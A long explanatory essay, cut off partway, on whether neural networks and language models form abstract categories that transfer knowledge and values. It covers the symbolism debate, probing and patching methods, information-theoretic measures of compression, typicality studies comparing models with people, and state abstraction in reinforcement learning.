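# Do neural networks learn abstract categories that carry knowledge and values to new situations?

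## What are symbols, categories and abstractions?

A category is a grouping that treats different things as the same for some purpose. People and some animals sort things into categories, and people also name them, so that a lesson from one case can guide what they do in new cases. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued for about forty years over whether artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, can learn categories that let them apply lessons to new cases in the same way.

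A woman eats a small brown mushroom with a cup-shaped base and falls ill. A week later she finds a larger, paler mushroom under a different kind of tree, and she leaves it alone because it has the same base. When she looked at each mushroom, a pattern of activity in her brain encoded it. That pattern is a *representation*, and its counterpart in an artificial network is a list of numbers, or vector. She grouped the two mushrooms as one kind of thing for the purpose of deciding what to eat, and that grouping is a *category*. To form it, she kept what the mushrooms shared (the base) and dropped what differed (size, colour and tree). This process is *abstraction*, a word that also refers to the resulting representation. She then used what she had learned in one situation in a different one, which is *transfer*. If she tells her brother "a cup at the base means poison", he can learn the category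 without getting ill himself. Her words are *symbols*, tokens that stand for something by convention or by their role in a system and that combine with other tokens by rules.

Cangelosi and Harnad (2000), in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*, built something close to this out of small neural networks. Their simulated foragers roam a grid with 40 mushrooms. Black spots on top mean that the forager should eat the mushroom, and a dark stalk means that it should mark the place. If a mushroom has both, the forager should eat it, mark the place and come back later. Three other features vary but don't affect what the forager should do. Each network processes its input through five internal units, so it represents a mushroom as five numbers. Before learning, the representations of the four kinds of mushroom were mixed together. After the networks learned by trial,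 error and correction, representations of the same kind were closer together (the spread within the "eat" kind fell from 0.32 to 0.12), and the distance between the "eat" and "mark" kinds had grown from 0.57 to 1.47.

Some of the foragers then learned when to return to a mushroom by using only other foragers' calls, without perceiving the mushroom's features. The best of them returned correctly to 54.7 mushrooms on average, compared with 44.1 for those that learned from the mushrooms themselves. The comparison favors the listeners because a call leaves out the three irrelevant features, though a large part of a name's purpose is to save the listener from having to sort those out.

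### Three properties that come apart

Discussions of "abstract" or "symbolic" representation often do not distinguish between invariance to detail, discreteness and free combination by rules. A representation is invariant when it stays much the same while irrelevant details change. It is discrete when it has separate parts that one can remove or swap individually. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one can easily remove "red" from the phrase "a red dog", but in a picture of a red dog, the patch that shows the red also shows the dog.

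"Anna called Tom" and "Tom called Anna" have the same parts but mean different things, because the parts occupy different positions. A position, such as caller or person called, is a *role*, and whatever occupies it is a *filler*. *Binding* means recording which filler occupies which role. Combination is free when any suitable filler can go into any role without changing.

A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. People can tell at a glance which of two flocks of birds is larger, whatever the birds' colour, so the sense of quantity is invariant, but it is graded and has no separate parts. A tourist's phrase book is discrete, with one entry per sentence, but it abstracts nothing. Maps combine parts, since a marker for a tree can go anywhere, but moving the marker changes its relation to everything else on the map. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum therefore argue in *The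 Best Game in Town* that maps lack full independence of role and filler.

Even a name may not be a symbol. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad says that we can tell two horses apart just by judging how alike they are, but that identifying something as a horse takes a detector for features that all horses share and that animals we might mistake for horses lack. A creature with such detectors and a name for each has categories, but Harnad thinks these are only "an inert taxonomy" until it can combine the names into statements.

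Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend the view that much of thinking runs on a *language of thought*, a set of internal representations with a grammar. They identify a language of thought by six properties, including discrete parts, independence of role and filler, and abstract content. They treat these properties as "(somewhat) independent axes" but predict that they will tend to occur together. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, replies that discrete parts and role-filler independence do not fit well with how people think. On either view, finding invariance in a neural network is not enough to show that it has symbols.

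### The dispute over symbols in networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) sets out the best-known argument against neural networks as models of the mind. ("Connectionism" is the older name for the programme of explaining thought with such networks.) Anyone who knows English and understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a pattern Fodor and Pylyshyn call *systematicity*. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book could easily understand one sentence and not the other, since each entry can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by saying that the two sentences have the same parts and the same grammar. They argue that thoughts are systematic too, so thoughts must also have parts and a grammar. They expect the same of animals. For example, an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which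 the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that networks gave no such guarantee. Suppose a network represents John's love for the girl by switching on three features: John-as-lover, loving, and girl-as-beloved. We use the name "John" in labeling the features, but inside the network John-as-lover is no more related to John-as-beloved than to an unrelated feature such as having a handle. The network could therefore represent John loving the girl but be unable to represent the girl loving John. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that engineers could wire a network to store and combine genuine symbols, but they say it would then merely implement a symbolic mind, much as circuits implement a word processor, and the explanation of thinking would still lie with the symbols. *Systematicity redux* spells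 out the resulting dilemma: connectionists either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by building a language of thought, in which case they offer no alternative to one.

Much depends on whether networks really lack structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations into them. The most developed reply of this kind was the tensor product, cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's method for binding fillers to roles using only vectors. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that the original elements do not keep their identity inside the combined vector. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reported that it was still generally unclear whether this and similar designs met the challenge.

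The premise about people is also open to doubt. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* estimates that when experimenters teach adults something new, they give the systematic answer perhaps 70 to 90 per cent of the time. That is high, but well below the 100 per cent that a built-in grammar would guarantee.

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus focuses on rules that operate on variables and apply to every instance in their domain. The English rule "add -ed to the stem" works even for a newly coined verb, because it operates on the variable *stem* rather than a list of known verbs. Copying shows why such rules might be hard for a network. Imagine a simple network with one output unit per digit, which learns to copy binary numbers from examples that all end in 0. The rule "give back *x*" fits every example, and so does "copy the other digits and always end in 0".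 Training has only pushed the last unit towards 0, so the network will typically turn 1011 into 1010, whereas a person would copy the number correctly. Marcus outlines several ways a neural system could be organised to handle symbols, and thinks such systems are the more likely basis for language.

An observer can tell whether a speaker has learned a rule or memorised a list by testing them on something new. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and how to combine them, and another has memorised 100 separate meanings. They behave identically on those 100 sentences but differ when someone introduces a new name in a single sentence, because only the first speaker can then understand that name with the other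 nine predicates. Tests of neural networks still follow much the same plan.

Harnad accepted that the networks of his day lacked this kind of combination, but he thought symbol systems had an equally serious problem. A symbol system in the strict sense manipulates tokens by their shape alone, under explicit rules, and this doesn't give the tokens meaning. Similarly, someone who tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would only go from one meaningless string to another. Harnad proposed a hybrid in which networks learn to detect basic categories from sensory input, names are attached to these detectors, and new symbols get their meaning by combining those names. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify the first zebra she sees.

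Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that current networks match people closely enough on the traditional behavioural tests to undermine the old argument that such behaviour is evidence of symbols. They add that these networks learned from text and code that symbolic systems had generated, and that researchers have yet to work out how the networks represent symbolic structure internally.

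### Inside a language model

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies the activity arriving on each link by that link's weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. During training, an algorithm, usually backpropagation, calculates how much each weight contributed to each error and adjusts the weight slightly.

A large language model is a very big neural network that learns to predict the next *token* (a word, part of a word or a symbol) from the tokens before it. Griffiths and colleagues say these models are usually trained on trillions of tokens. Most use a design called the *transformer*. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. This vector, often thousands of numbers long, is the token's *embedding*. Words with similar uses, such as "mushroom" and "toadstool", tend to have embeddings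 that point in similar directions.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total at each position in the text is the *residual stream*, and each layer reads from it and writes to it. The feed-forward part of a layer works on one position at a time. Each layer also has many *attention heads*, which move information between positions. A head scores the current position and every earlier one for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix information from these positions. In "Anna picked a mushroom and then dropped it", a head working at "it" might put most of its weight on "mushroom" and copy what the model has computed there to "it". Griffiths and colleagues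 liken this to looking up an address in memory, an operation central to symbolic computing. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

### Decoding, generalisation and dependence

Researchers can read and change every number inside a language model, which they can't do with a brain. A *probe* is a simple decoder that reads a category from the model's activity. To look for the category "poisonous", a researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the vectors, labels each sentence by whether it describes something poisonous, and fits a weighted sum of the vector's numbers that separates the two labels. *Activation patching* tests whether activity at one place in the model affects its output. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about a poisonous mushroom and a matching one about an edible mushroom,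 copies the activity at that place from the first run into the second, and checks whether the model's continuation changes. *Steering* changes a vector *h* to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a chosen direction and α sets the strength.

These tools can provide three levels of evidence for a claim about a category. The weakest is *decoding*, in which a probe reads the category from the network's activity. This shows only that the information is present. In the mushroom world, one input unit reports the black spots, and even in a network with random weights some trace of that unit will reach the five internal ones, so a probe might well find "spotted" in a forager that has learned nothing. With thousands of numbers per vector and only a few hundred examples, a probe can also fit almost any labelling, including a meaningless one. Testing the probe on new examples of the same kind will reveal this overfitting,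 but it won't reveal whether the probe relies on a different feature that always accompanies the category. If every poisonous mushroom in the sentences is also red, the probe may be reading colour.

The next rung is *generalisation*, where the decoding also works on new cases. The researcher fits the probe on sentences about brown and white mushrooms and tests it on red ones, or fits it on mushrooms and tests it on berries. A decoder's accuracy on conditions it was not fitted on is its *cross-condition generalisation performance* (CCGP). A high score means that the network encodes "poisonous" in much the same way across those conditions, rather than using a separate code for each kind of mushroom. An *out-of-distribution test* measures whether the network's answers are also correct on cases that differ systematically from its training data, as the new name did in Evans's toy language. But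 even a fully general code may have no effect on what the network does.

*Dependence* is the highest rung, and it requires that changing the representation changes the behaviour in the way the category predicts. For example, if patching the representation from "edible" to "poisonous" makes the model end a story with a trip to hospital instead of supper, the model was using that representation. Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a network's output. A careful experiment therefore compares the chosen direction with random ones of the same size and checks that unrelated behaviour doesn't change. It also tests the intervention on new cases, because a patch that works only in the sentences it came from shows that the representation causes the behaviour, but not that it is abstract.

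### Learned values and trained dispositions

The woman in the wood carried over an expectation of harm as well as a fact about the base of a stem. A *learned value* is the reward, good or bad, that a learner has come to expect from a thing, a state or an action. Many programs that learn by reward represent it as an explicit number and use it to choose what to do.

A *trained disposition* is a tendency in a model's behaviour that training has produced, such as a chatbot's tendency to decline to say which wild mushrooms are safe to eat. Developers and researchers often call such tendencies the model's "values", but they differ from learned values, which are estimates of reward inside the network. The two are easy to confuse because developers commonly use rewards to instil dispositions. The rewards alter the weights during training, but afterwards the model may keep declining without computing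 any expected reward. Counting its refusals measures the disposition. To show that the model also has a learned value, a researcher would have to find an estimate of reward inside the network and show that the refusals depend on it.

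## How do categories compress detail, and do language models compress as people do?

The woman who left the second mushroom alone used one fact about it and ignored the rest. Information theory lets researchers measure, in bits, how much detail a category like hers leaves out, and work out when the loss is worthwhile. Several groups have recently used it to study the categories inside language models, and one concluded that the models compress more efficiently than people do. Models and people agree on many category boundaries, but the claim about efficiency is much weaker because it comes largely from how the researchers computed the score.

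### Counting what a category leaves out

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a zoo receives a crate that is equally likely to hold any one of eight animals: a cobra, a scorpion, a box jellyfish, a stonefish, a rabbit, a hen, a goldfish or a tadpole. Three yes-or-no questions can identify the animal, so a label with its name carries 3 bits. A label that reads only "dangerous" (the first four) or "harmless" (the last four) carries 1 bit. It leaves out the other 2 bits, so the animal could still be any of four.

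Whether this matters depends on what she has to decide. The label is enough if she is choosing between thick gloves and bare hands, but it doesn't help her choose between a tank and a cage, because two of the dangerous animals and two of the harmless ones live in water. She could make both choices if there were four labels, such as "dangerous, needs a tank", and each label would take 2 bits.

The 1 bit that the short label carries is the *mutual information* between animal and category, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For N equally likely items X, sorted into categories C with n_c items in category c, it is

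I(X;C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

For the crate this gives 3 − (4 × 2 + 4 × 2)/8 = 1.

*Rate-distortion theory*, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, weighs the bits against the errors. The *rate* is the mutual information between the original, X, and its compressed version, X̂. The *distortion*, d(X, X̂), is the cost of taking one for the other, and whoever applies the theory has to choose that cost. The best compression has the lowest value of

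I(X; X̂) + λ E[d(X, X̂)]

where E stands for the average and λ is the number of bits worth spending to avoid one unit of cost.

Suppose mistaking one animal for another of the same kind carries a penalty of 1, and mistaking a dangerous animal for a harmless one, or the reverse, carries a penalty of 10. With the full name on the crate, the keeper makes no mistakes, and the total is 3. With the short label, she guesses among four animals and is wrong three times in four, so the total at λ = 1 is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. With no label, the average total is 5.375, so the two categories give the lowest total. At λ = 4, which gives mistakes more weight, the totals are 3, 4 and 21.5, and the full name is best. The two categories help only because some mistakes are much worse than others. If every mistake had the same penalty, they would not give the lowest total at any λ.

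Choosing a cost for every possible mistake is awkward, and for words it is often arbitrary. In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek published an alternative, the *information bottleneck*, which replaces the list of costs with a second variable, Y: whatever the compressed version should help to predict. The best representation Z of an input X minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

Here I(X;Z) is how much detail about the input Z keeps, so a lower value means more compression. I(Z;Y) is how much information Z carries about Y, the thing to be predicted, and β sets how many bits of detail one relevant bit is worth. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes the two extremes. The best Z treats all inputs as the same when β is near zero, and keeps everything in the input that helps predict Y when β is very large.

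If Y is whether the animal is dangerous and β is 2, the full name scores 3 − 2 = 1, the short label 1 − 2 = −1, and a blank label 0. The short label is best because it has the lowest score. If Y is instead whether the animal lives in water, the keeper learns nothing about Y from the short label, so it scores 1 and a blank label is better. How well a category compresses therefore depends on what it is used for. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) recounts how linguists have applied the same formula to whole vocabularies, including colour words.

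Coarse categories also make individual things harder to tell apart. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, worked out the exchange rate for a simple system that treats two things as similar if they lie within a certain distance of each other, and can't compare them at all beyond it. The system holds two items in memory. In one task it meets a new item and has to pick the stored item closest to it (generalisation). In another it meets one of the stored items again and has to pick which one it is (identification). Let b be the share of all possible items that count as similar to a given one. If items are spread evenly and there is no noise, the chances of a correct answer are

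generalisation = ½ + b − b²

identification = 1 − b/2

When b is close to 0, identification is perfect and generalisation is at chance. At b = ½, generalisation reaches its maximum of 75 per cent, and identification has fallen to the same level. As b increases further, both get worse. Identification also falls as more items are held in memory, to about 25 per cent with eight items at b = ½, according to the formula. The conflict comes from the limited range of the comparison. A system that could measure even tiny similarities exactly could do both tasks almost perfectly. But a small network that Nurisso and colleagues trained developed a limited range by itself, and its performance closely followed the predicted curves.

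### From chunks to variables

These formulas score a set of categories, but they don't produce one. Wu, Dayan and colleagues (2024), in *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences*, wrote a program that finds its own categories in a stream of symbols, and then checked whether they helped with new streams. The program, called HVM (for "hierarchical variable learning model"), is a conventional algorithm that keeps counts, so its categories are easy to inspect. It works in rounds:

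1. It cuts the sequence into the largest units it knows. At the start these are single symbols.
2. It counts how often each unit occurs and how often each follows each other one.
3. Where two units occur together more often than chance would explain, it joins them into a new unit, a *chunk*.
4. Where different chunks occur with the same neighbour before and the same neighbour after, it groups them into a *variable*. It then stores a new chunk made of the left neighbour, the variable and the right neighbour.
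5. It deletes whatever it did not use and goes through the sequence again.

Suppose the program has processed "the old dog slept" and "the cat slept", using English words in place of its symbols. Both "old dog" and "cat" come after "the" and before "slept", so it creates a variable V that stands for either and stores "the V slept". In the next round, "the V slept" is a single unit that can become part of a longer chunk or a member of another variable, so abstractions build up in layers.

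HVM's variables are more limited than the ones Marcus had in mind, which cover new cases as well as familiar ones. An HVM variable is a list of chunks that the program has already seen in a given slot. It is a category whose members are grouped by what appears around them.

HVM is a decent compressor. Wu and colleagues ran it on 1,000-character snippets from four collections of English text and measured how probable each snippet was under what it had learned. HVM did better on all four collections than an earlier program that learns chunks but no variables. It did better than LZ78, a standard compression algorithm, on two collections and worse on the other two.

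In a memory experiment that tested transfer, 112 people had to recall sequences of twelve colours. If each colour is written as a letter, one group saw BADFDCBFFEDB on all 40 training trials. The other group saw BXDFDXBFFXDB, where each X was A, C or E at random. Both groups then saw a new pattern, DXBFFXDBBXFD, again with a random colour for each X. The group trained with varying colours recalled the new sequences faster.

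Counting the bits in each sequence helps to explain why. Once someone has learned the fixed sequence, it contains no new information. The varying one has three slots to fill on every trial, each with three possibilities, which adds 3 × log₂ 3, or about 4.8 bits. But the learner also gets groups that can be reused. Two of the four-colour groups in the new pattern, DXBF and FXDB, had already occurred in training, in other positions. Someone who had stored "D, then any of three, then B and F" could reuse it at once, while someone who had stored DCBF could use it only when the slot held C.

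HVM behaved much like the people. The less probable a sequence was under HVM's current chunks and variables, the longer people took to recall it, with a correlation of 0.86 in training and 0.70 after the switch. HVM matched people's recall times after the switch more closely than any other model tested. But the program without variables also did better on the new pattern after varied training, so a transfer benefit alone doesn't prove that a learner has formed variables.

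Wu and colleagues gave the same sequences and instructions to GPT-2, three versions of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3 in their prompts, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the next symbol. During training, the language models' probabilities tracked human recall times better than the cognitive models' did. This advantage disappeared after the switch, when it made no difference to any language model's probabilities whether the prompt had contained fixed or varying sequences. The language models had learned the training sequences, but this didn't help them with the new ones.

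All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't show what current systems can do. The comparison may also have put the models at a disadvantage. The people saw twelve separate colours, but a language model's tokenizer can split a string like BADFDCBFFEDB into tokens several letters long, so that the varying slot shares a token with its neighbours.

The clearest link between compression and transfer comes from HVM alone. Wu and colleagues let it build more and more layers of abstraction and tested each version on a new sequence. With every added layer, HVM assigned the new sequence a higher probability. The program without variables also improved, but levelled off at a worse score. HVM's chunks also became more uncertain, because a chunk stored as "the V slept" doesn't specify who slept. In HVM, at least, leaving out such detail allows the chunks to fit new cases. People seem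 to make a similar trade-off. *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo* (Wu, 2025) reports that they use abstract patterns to reduce what they must remember and apply those patterns to new sequences.

### Better and worse members

People see some members of a category as better examples than others, whereas a label such as "dangerous" treats everything under it alike. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of its category each item was, and they answered readily. A robin, for instance, is a very good example of a bird, and an orange is a better example of a fruit than a squash is. This gradation is called *typicality*, and the best example is the *prototype*. Rosch's work led to prototype theory, in which categories form around their best examples rather than a list of features that every member shares. In a rival account, exemplar theory, people store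 individual cases and compare new ones with them. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg showed in 1978 that membership itself is a matter of degree, so that a dress is clearly clothing but a sticking plaster is only doubtfully so.

Typicality is a good test of how much detail a representation keeps, because a category label alone discards it. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised the typicality ratings from Rosch's studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared these ratings with the embeddings of more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion weights. For each item, they took the "static" embedding from the model's initial lookup table and the vectors from all later layers when the word appeared in the sentence "This is a ___."

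Shani and colleagues sorted the vectors with *k-means*, an algorithm that divides points into K groups. It assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They set K to the number of human categories and compared the resulting groups with the human ones using *adjusted mutual information*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. They report agreement well above chance but well short of a match, averaging about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for the best layer of each model.

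Model size made little difference in English. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times bigger. BERT is an *encoder*, a model that uses the words on both sides of a position, whereas most chatbots are *decoders*, which use only the words before it. Word2Vec and GloVe, two sets of fixed word vectors from 2013 and 2014, did about as well as modern models at their best. Evidently, much of how people group everyday nouns can be recovered from which words appear near each other, without a large network.

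The exact numbers may be unreliable. Choosing the layer with the best score and then reporting that same score biases it upward. The average of 0.45 is also hard to reconcile with the appendix's breakdown of the static results by data set, which has no value above about 0.29 and has values under 0.04 for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close in direction the vector for an item, such as "robin", is to the vector for its category name, "bird", and compared the resulting order with people's typicality ratings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders match, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. Most decoders scored below 0.15 with static embeddings. BERT reached 0.38 on the smallest data set and about 0.25 on the others. Word2Vec scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The text half of CLIP, a model trained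 to match captions to pictures, scored highest, at 0.53.

Word2Vec was trained only on text, so these figures don't show that training on text destroys typicality. They may have more to do with where in the models the researchers looked. In a decoder, the static embedding is only the starting point of the computation, and Llama's tokenizer splits these items into about 2.2 pieces on average, whose vectors Shani and colleagues then averaged. They found that the number of pieces did not explain their results. They also describe the measure inconsistently. The main text describes comparing each item with its category's name, while the appendix captions describe a comparison with the centre of a cluster, which is a different test.

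In the layers where the models separated categories best, their match to human typicality judgments was generally even weaker than in the static embeddings. This fits the idea of compression fairly closely, because a layer that represents all birds similarly may well lose information about which birds are more typical.

Shani and colleagues also tracked how the categories formed during training, using 57 saved versions of the model OLMo-7B, from 1,000 to 557,000 training steps. Agreement with human categories rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then rose more slowly. During this slower phase, the layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd.

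### Do models compress "better" than people?

The boldest claim in *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that language models strike a more efficient balance between compression and meaning than people do. It rests on a score that combines the two theories above:

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its category)

The first term is the number of bits that the categories carry about the items, as in the crate example. The second is a distortion, which Shani and colleagues compute from the model's embeddings, with β set to 1. A lower score is better. They scored both the k-means groups and the human categories, and the k-means groups scored lower for every number of groups they tried. They concluded that the models favour statistical compactness, while people keep "inefficient" categories that are richer and more flexible.

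This comparison favours the k-means groups over human categories, because k-means works by reducing squared distances to group centres, and the second term of L is the average of those same distances. The distances are also calculated from the model's own vectors, which people never saw, so people had no reason to form categories that look compact among them.

If a model's embeddings were single numbers, robin might be at 0, bat at 2, penguin at 8 and whale at 10, perhaps because texts about robins and bats mention flying and texts about penguins and whales mention the sea. With two groups, k-means puts robin with bat and penguin with whale. Each animal is then 1 away from its group's centre, so the distortion (the mean squared distance) is 1. People group the animals into birds and mammals, whose centres are at 4 and 6. Each animal is then 4 away from its centre, so the distortion is 16.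 Both groupings carry 1 bit, so adding bits and distortion gives k-means a score of 2 and people a score of 17. Lower is better, so the human grouping scores worse, even though it separates the animals that lay eggs from those that don't and the k-means grouping does not.

Once adjusted mutual information had shown that the two groupings differ, k-means was almost certain to get the lower (better) score. Human categories could in principle have scored better, because k-means doesn't always find the best grouping and ignores the bits term, but they were at a large disadvantage. The efficiency result therefore adds little to the finding that agreement was about 0.55 and not 1.

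Shani and colleagues explain that they had no outside variable to use as Y in the information bottleneck, so they used closeness within each category instead. Their measure therefore leaves out what made categories useful in the zoo, which was that they help someone make predictions. If Y were "lays eggs" or "has feathers", the human categories in the toy case would easily beat the k-means groups.

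The score also depends on the scale of the vectors, because β, which sets the balance between the two terms, is fixed at 1. Doubling every number in a model's embeddings would quadruple the distortion and leave the bits unchanged. The researchers varied β in an appendix and found that the ratio of distortion to bits stayed steadier for encoders than for decoders, but this doesn't solve the problem for the comparison with people.

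A fairer test would score human categories against random groupings of the same sizes in the same embedding space, to show whether the human categories are compact at all by the model's measure. Another would build a space from people's similarity judgments and score the models' groups there. In that space, the models' groups would probably be less efficient than the human categories.

Shani and colleagues also report that L does not predict how capable a model is, and they take this as support for the view that compactness and usefulness are different things. They compared L with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 13 models and found a correlation of −0.20 (p = 0.51). This is too little data to settle the matter either way, because with 13 models a correlation has to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. Since a lower L is better, the weak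 trend they found links better compression with higher scores.

Conklin and colleagues found a clear relation by measuring compression differently. They used running text from the web instead of a list of nouns, and they kept the bottleneck's Y, with X as the text a model has read and Y as the text that follows. To estimate the information in a model's vectors, they compared each vector with a fixed set of random directions and turned the similarities into probabilities. They divided the information the vectors carry about the text that follows by the information they carry about the text already read. A high ratio means that the model keeps little information that doesn't help prediction.

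Across 47 models, this ratio correlated at 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. The amount of information about the coming text alone did not correlate with performance (0.08), while models that kept less information about the input tended to do somewhat better (−0.38). Good performance was therefore associated with discarding details of the input that don't help predict the coming text. The ratio did not predict how well a model follows instructions.

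Conklin and colleagues also traced compression during the training of OLMo2 7B, a later relative of the model that Shani and colleagues studied. Information about the output rose first, and then information about the input slowly fell, as Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky had predicted in 2015. A version with 1 billion weights went through only the first phase. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge earlier work on simple networks in which the second phase depended on the type of unit, or in which networks generalised without compressing. They also compare their models with a line that is easier to compute than the true limit of the information bottleneck, so their description of the models as near "optimal" is generous. Their correlation between compression and performance can't show that compression causes the performance, because the models also differ in data, size and training. It is still better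 evidence on this point than results from 13 models on one exam, though it involves no comparison with people.

### Closer matches by other methods

Other recent studies find more agreement between models and people, and they differ from Shani and colleagues mainly in the task they give the model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B definitions instead of single words. The prompt contained example definitions paired with words, followed by a new definition such as "Earth's natural satellite". The researchers took the model's representation just before it supplied the word. With 24 examples, the model supplied the right word 89 per cent of the time. A definition also picks out one sense of an ambiguous word like "bat", whereas a single static vector has to cover all of them.

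The similarities between these representations followed human judgments fairly well. On a standard set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the rank correlation was 0.78, against 0.46 for FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors. Xu and colleagues also used a task in which people see three objects and pick the odd one out. The model's representations predicted 52.4 per cent of the choices. Guessing would predict 33.3 per cent, and people disagree enough that no method could be expected to exceed 67.7 per cent. The model covered a little over half of that range, and FastText covered less than a third.

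Researchers can also ask models for such judgments directly, without examining their vectors. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects, from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. From each set of choices, they derived a space of 66 dimensions, many of which had an obvious meaning, such as "animal-related". The models' spaces aligned strongly with the human one. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) used the same approach with 77 models and 35,000 choices from each. These behavioural tests show that a model can produce human-like similarities when asked, but not which of its layers, if any, has that structure.

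The probabilities that models give to sentences also partly reflect typicality, even if the angle between two word vectors doesn't show it. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared these probabilities for pairs of Italian sentences stating that one thing is a type of another. One sentence in each pair used an example that comes readily to people, and the other used a less available example. The models favoured the more typical example more reliably when the two differed widely in how readily they came to people, but struggled with categories for which people had named many examples.

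When asked for a single example of a category, models name the prototype more often than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of various categories and compared their answers with those of American undergraduates from around 2004. For a tree, 95 per cent of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31 per cent of the students' first answers. Orange was the first fruit named by 14 per cent of students, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. In this sense, models compress categories more than people do, because they rarely give any answer but the most common one. But models trained on overlapping text are not independent of one another in the way that students are, and a model can answer "oak" every time while still representing elm and ash as good examples of trees.

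The odd-one-out tests all use concrete objects. Models agree with people much less about abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list properties of abstract words, and compared how often each model and people drew on the senses, social life and other kinds of experience for each word. Even the strongest models correlated with people at only about 0.33, while groups of people correlate with each other at about 0.91. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

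## How does a category carry a learned value to something new?

Two foragers can sort mushrooms into the same kinds and still choose differently, because they can't learn what a mushroom is worth from sorting alone. A category begins to guide choices when a reward or an injury from one member changes what the learner expects from the others. Computer scientists have worked out when a learner can safely extend values from one member to others, and how much it can lose by doing so. In people, fear spreads from one member of a category to others even when they look nothing alike. Symbols make some difficult choices much easier for apes and small children, but animals have managed the same tasks without them.

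### One value for each kind

In *reinforcement learning*, a learner (usually a program) improves its choices through reward. At each step it is in some *state*, a full description of the current situation. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value function* V(s) gives the total reward that the learner can expect if it starts in state s and keeps to a given policy, with later rewards counting for less:

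V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same total for a learner that begins with action a. An asterisk, as in V* and Q*, marks the values under the best possible policy.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) studies learners that use a *state abstraction*, a function φ that maps each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). The learner receives only φ(s), so it stores one value for all the states that map to the same abstract state. Whatever it learns in one of these states applies immediately to the others.

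Suppose mushrooms differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they have a cup-shaped base or orange gills. Each new mushroom is equally likely to have any of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible appearances. Eating one with a cup-shaped base gives a reward of −10, eating any other gives +1, and the other nine features don't affect the reward.

A learner that keeps a separate value for each of the 1,024 appearances needs about 7,700 meals, on average, to try them all. After 20 meals, the chance that it has already tried a mushroom that looks like the next one is about 2 per cent. A learner that keeps one value for "cup" and one for "no cup" needs three meals, on average, to try both kinds. It then has the right value for all 1,024 appearances, though it has tasted only a few of them. If rewards vary from meal to meal, the advantage lasts much longer. After 10,240 meals, the first learner has about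 ten samples for each appearance and the second has about 5,120 for each category, so the random error in the second learner's estimates is about 23 times smaller.

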